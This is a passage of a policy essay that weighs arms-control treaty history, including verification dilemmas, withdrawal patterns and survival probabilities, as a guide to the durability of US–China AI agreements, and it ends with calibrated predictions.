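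The comparison has other limits. Nobody knows how much military advantage a country gains when its AI can handle software tasks three times as long. The growth also applies mainly to outsiders and cheats, because a member that had given notice would still have to respect the limit. Finke's short notice period allows for this growth but gives the remaining members less warning. Scher and colleagues' draft gives them a full year, and would also require a departing state to give up AI infrastructure, whereas the United States kept all its missile factories when it left the INF Treaty. Members could also lock chips through their hardware or keep them in a third country. Such measures would probably discourage withdrawal more than a long notice period.

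A pause on AI could become less stable even if every member obeyed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause during which countries keep installing chips. The visible gap between the leader and the follower stays the same, but the later the follower broke the agreement, the faster it could close the gap. Suppose the follower would need 12 months to catch up at first, and the leader would need 3 months to restart its own work. The leader has 9 months to spare. If the follower then doubles its chips and can work twice as fast, catching up takes 6 months and the leader has 3 to spare. After another doubling, catching up takes 3 months and the leader has no time to spare.

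These numbers are invented, and the paper's own example is less alarming. In it, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were enough to do serious harm. The model is a good argument for limiting the number of chips as well as how developers use them.

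### When inspections reveal too much

An AI agreement would need monitoring that catches violations quickly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that such monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn how to defeat the country they inspect. A deal must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating but secure enough that the inspecting state does not exploit what it learns.

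Suppose a country gains 10 points by cheating undetected and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. But suppose any inspections that catch more than half of violations would also expose weak points in its air defences, and its rival would then prefer attacking to keeping the deal. No level of inspection satisfies both governments, so they keep arming even though a deal would save them both money.

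Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the 1920s the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Large warships took years to build, in shipyards that spies could watch. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

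The INF negotiators avoided this problem by dropping inspections anywhere at any time and agreeing to monitor one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the gate could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Nobody found a similar solution in Iraq before the 2003 war. Inspectors needed access to presidential palaces and to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even though Iraq no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

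The theory explains why states fail to reach agreements and helps explain why they leave them. Coe and Vaynman note that the Iran deal provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear sites but none of military bases, where inspectors could have gathered targeting information. This limit made the deal acceptable to Iran and was later one of Trump's complaints about it. Inspections can also become riskier after a treaty is signed. Russia accepted American inspectors at its bomber bases in 2011, when the two countries were on better terms, and barred them during the war in Ukraine.

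In the model, fast technological progress alone does not rule out a deal, which is encouraging for AI. If monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing except whether countries were complying, a country that broke the agreement would start the same race that would have happened without it. Its rival would see the race begin, and so would lose nothing by having signed. But a fast-moving technology needs very good monitoring, which usually reveals more than compliance.

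Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, and AI has features of both. Large data centres are as hard to hide as warships, but outsiders cannot see what the chips are computing. Coe and Vaynman also think inspections are safer at sites run by civilian companies with no part in national security. Companies own most large AI data centres, but the computers an inspector would want to examine also hold their models and training methods, which a rival government would value.

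AI companies already face this trade-off without any treaty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An American company that withholds such evidence from its competitors would be very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials.

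Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could see the secrets and report only whether a state was complying. METR's assessment worked roughly like this. But China would have to trust an evaluator's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence, and the United States would have to trust that no spy had joined the evaluators. Both would have reason for doubt, since American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

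### What better verification would achieve

Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which reviews agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the best verification system had no known major failure and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. Weaker early systems did fail. Nuclear inspectors once concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared ones. Governments then strengthened the inspections.

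Baker concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, if governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, which would do for AI what the factory sensor did for missiles. Governments would also have to start with a modest inspection system that they could expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

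*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes verification methods as nascent and proposes several overlapping layers of checks, including security features in chips, accounting for computing power, and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This may be true, but more physical access worsens the conflict between transparency and security.

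Baker's record of no known failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would omit any undetected violation. Detection has seldom decided whether a treaty lasted. The United States caught Russia's INF violation and the treaty still ended, whereas the ban on biological weapons has kept all its members without routine inspections. Wasil and colleagues call verification essential, and it probably is for an AI limit, since rivals would not sign without it. But it would not stop a government from leaving because of a non-member or a change of president.

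### A survival calculation with invented rates

Suppose the United States and China each have a 3 per cent chance of leaving an AI agreement in any year. The chance that both stay for a given year is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent. The chance that both stay for ten years is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 54 per cent. Over thirty years it falls to about 16 per cent.

States don't leave treaties at a steady rate, and American exits have come under new presidents. Suppose an agreement has a 2 per cent chance of ending in each of ten ordinary years, and a 20 per cent chance in each of the two years after a change of ruling party. Its chance of surviving all twelve years is 0.98<sup>10</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or about 52 per cent. Halving the risk in the ordinary years would raise this to 58 per cent, while halving it in the two years after the change would raise it to 66 per cent. On these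 assumptions, diplomats would gain more by winning support from the opposition party than by preventing everyday disputes.

These rates are only illustrations, and the results depend heavily on them. If each party's yearly chance of leaving were 1 per cent instead of 3, an agreement would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years. At 6 per cent, it would have a 29 per cent chance. The arms control record has too few cases to show which rate is closest to the true one.

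The sums also assume that each country decides independently, but a single crisis might drive both out. If the two countries always left in the same year, the ten-year figure would rise from 54 to 74 per cent. The sums leave out expiry, which ended New START, and agreements that stop working long before anyone leaves, as the CFE Treaty did. They also hold the yearly risk constant, although faster AI progress or a new outsider could raise it sharply.

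### Unreliable, or long enough to be useful?

Pessimists can point to the many arms control limits that have ended since 2001. This record is a serious problem for the open-ended halt that Scher and colleagues propose, because the halt would probably fail if either the United States or China left.

Optimists can answer that the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, and that an AI agreement might not need to last that long. Finke's proposed agreement would run for five years at first. At the invented withdrawal rate of 3 per cent a year for each party, there would be about a three-in-four chance that two countries would both stay in for the full five years.

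A temporary limit is useful only if something valuable happens while it lasts. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, which they could not quickly replace when it ended. After an AI pause, developers might have more chips and better methods than before, and could quickly make several years' progress. A five-year pause would therefore be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control advanced AI, but could make matters worse if they did not. Past treaty withdrawals support the case for modest or short agreements much more than the case for a halt that must never be interrupted.

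### Where the comparison breaks down

Others think arms control is a poor guide because companies build AI and sell it for ordinary work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to curb military competition without losing the civilian benefits. Millions of people would notice a limit on AI, whereas hardly anyone outside the armed forces wanted the missiles that the INF Treaty banned.

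Coe and Vaynman describe a closer parallel from the 1920s, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to verify by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have done too much damage to their economies. A general limit on AI training would similarly be easier to verify than a rule against military AI alone, but it would also stop civilian projects. It would probably be acceptable only to governments that considered advanced AI extremely dangerous. Baker likewise warns that states may accept a smaller burden to verify AI agreements than nuclear ones as long as they give AI security a lower priority.

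Arms control agreements can work for technologies with commercial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an enormous civilian industry, and no member has withdrawn. Wasil and colleagues note that it also offers members help with peaceful chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. But the chemical industry lost little business because its customers did not want chemical weapons, whereas AI companies would lose their next product. Wasil and colleagues also report that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly to protect companies' secrets.

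The comparison with arms control treaties probably makes AI limits look too easy to agree on. It is a better guide to how governments would behave after signing, since the same presidents, legislatures and rivalries would be involved.

### Predictions

The probabilities below are judgements, and events can prove each prediction wrong.

There is a 95 per cent chance that the United States and China will have no binding agreement in force by the end of 2030 that both limits AI training and provides for inspections. Such an agreement would need 67 votes in the US Senate and verification methods that do not yet exist.

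**The incident channel will be interrupted but not abandoned.** Neither government will formally renounce it before the end of 2029 (85 per cent). But one of them will publicly cancel or suspend talks under the AI dialogue for at least three months over another issue, such as Taiwan (70 per cent). China and Russia have both broken off nuclear talks with the United States over other disputes.

There is a 90 per cent chance that no country or company that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 will announce its withdrawal before the end of 2028. The declaration requires too little of its signers to make a public exit worthwhile.

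If the United States joins an agreement limiting AI training and later withdraws, there is a 65 per cent chance that the president will announce the withdrawal within two years of a change of ruling party. Three of the four American withdrawals since 2001 fit this pattern, and Open Skies is the exception. There is a 90 per cent chance that the United States will blame a non-member or a violation in its official notice.

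If an AI agreement between rivals includes inspections and later collapses, there is a 75 per cent chance that one party will have stopped or seriously restricted inspections at least six months before the agreement legally ends. Russia did this under the CFE Treaty and New START.

The broader argument would be wrong if a limit on AI training survived two changes of ruling party in Washington and a serious challenge from a country outside the agreement. None of the agreements that the United States has left since 2001 had survived both.
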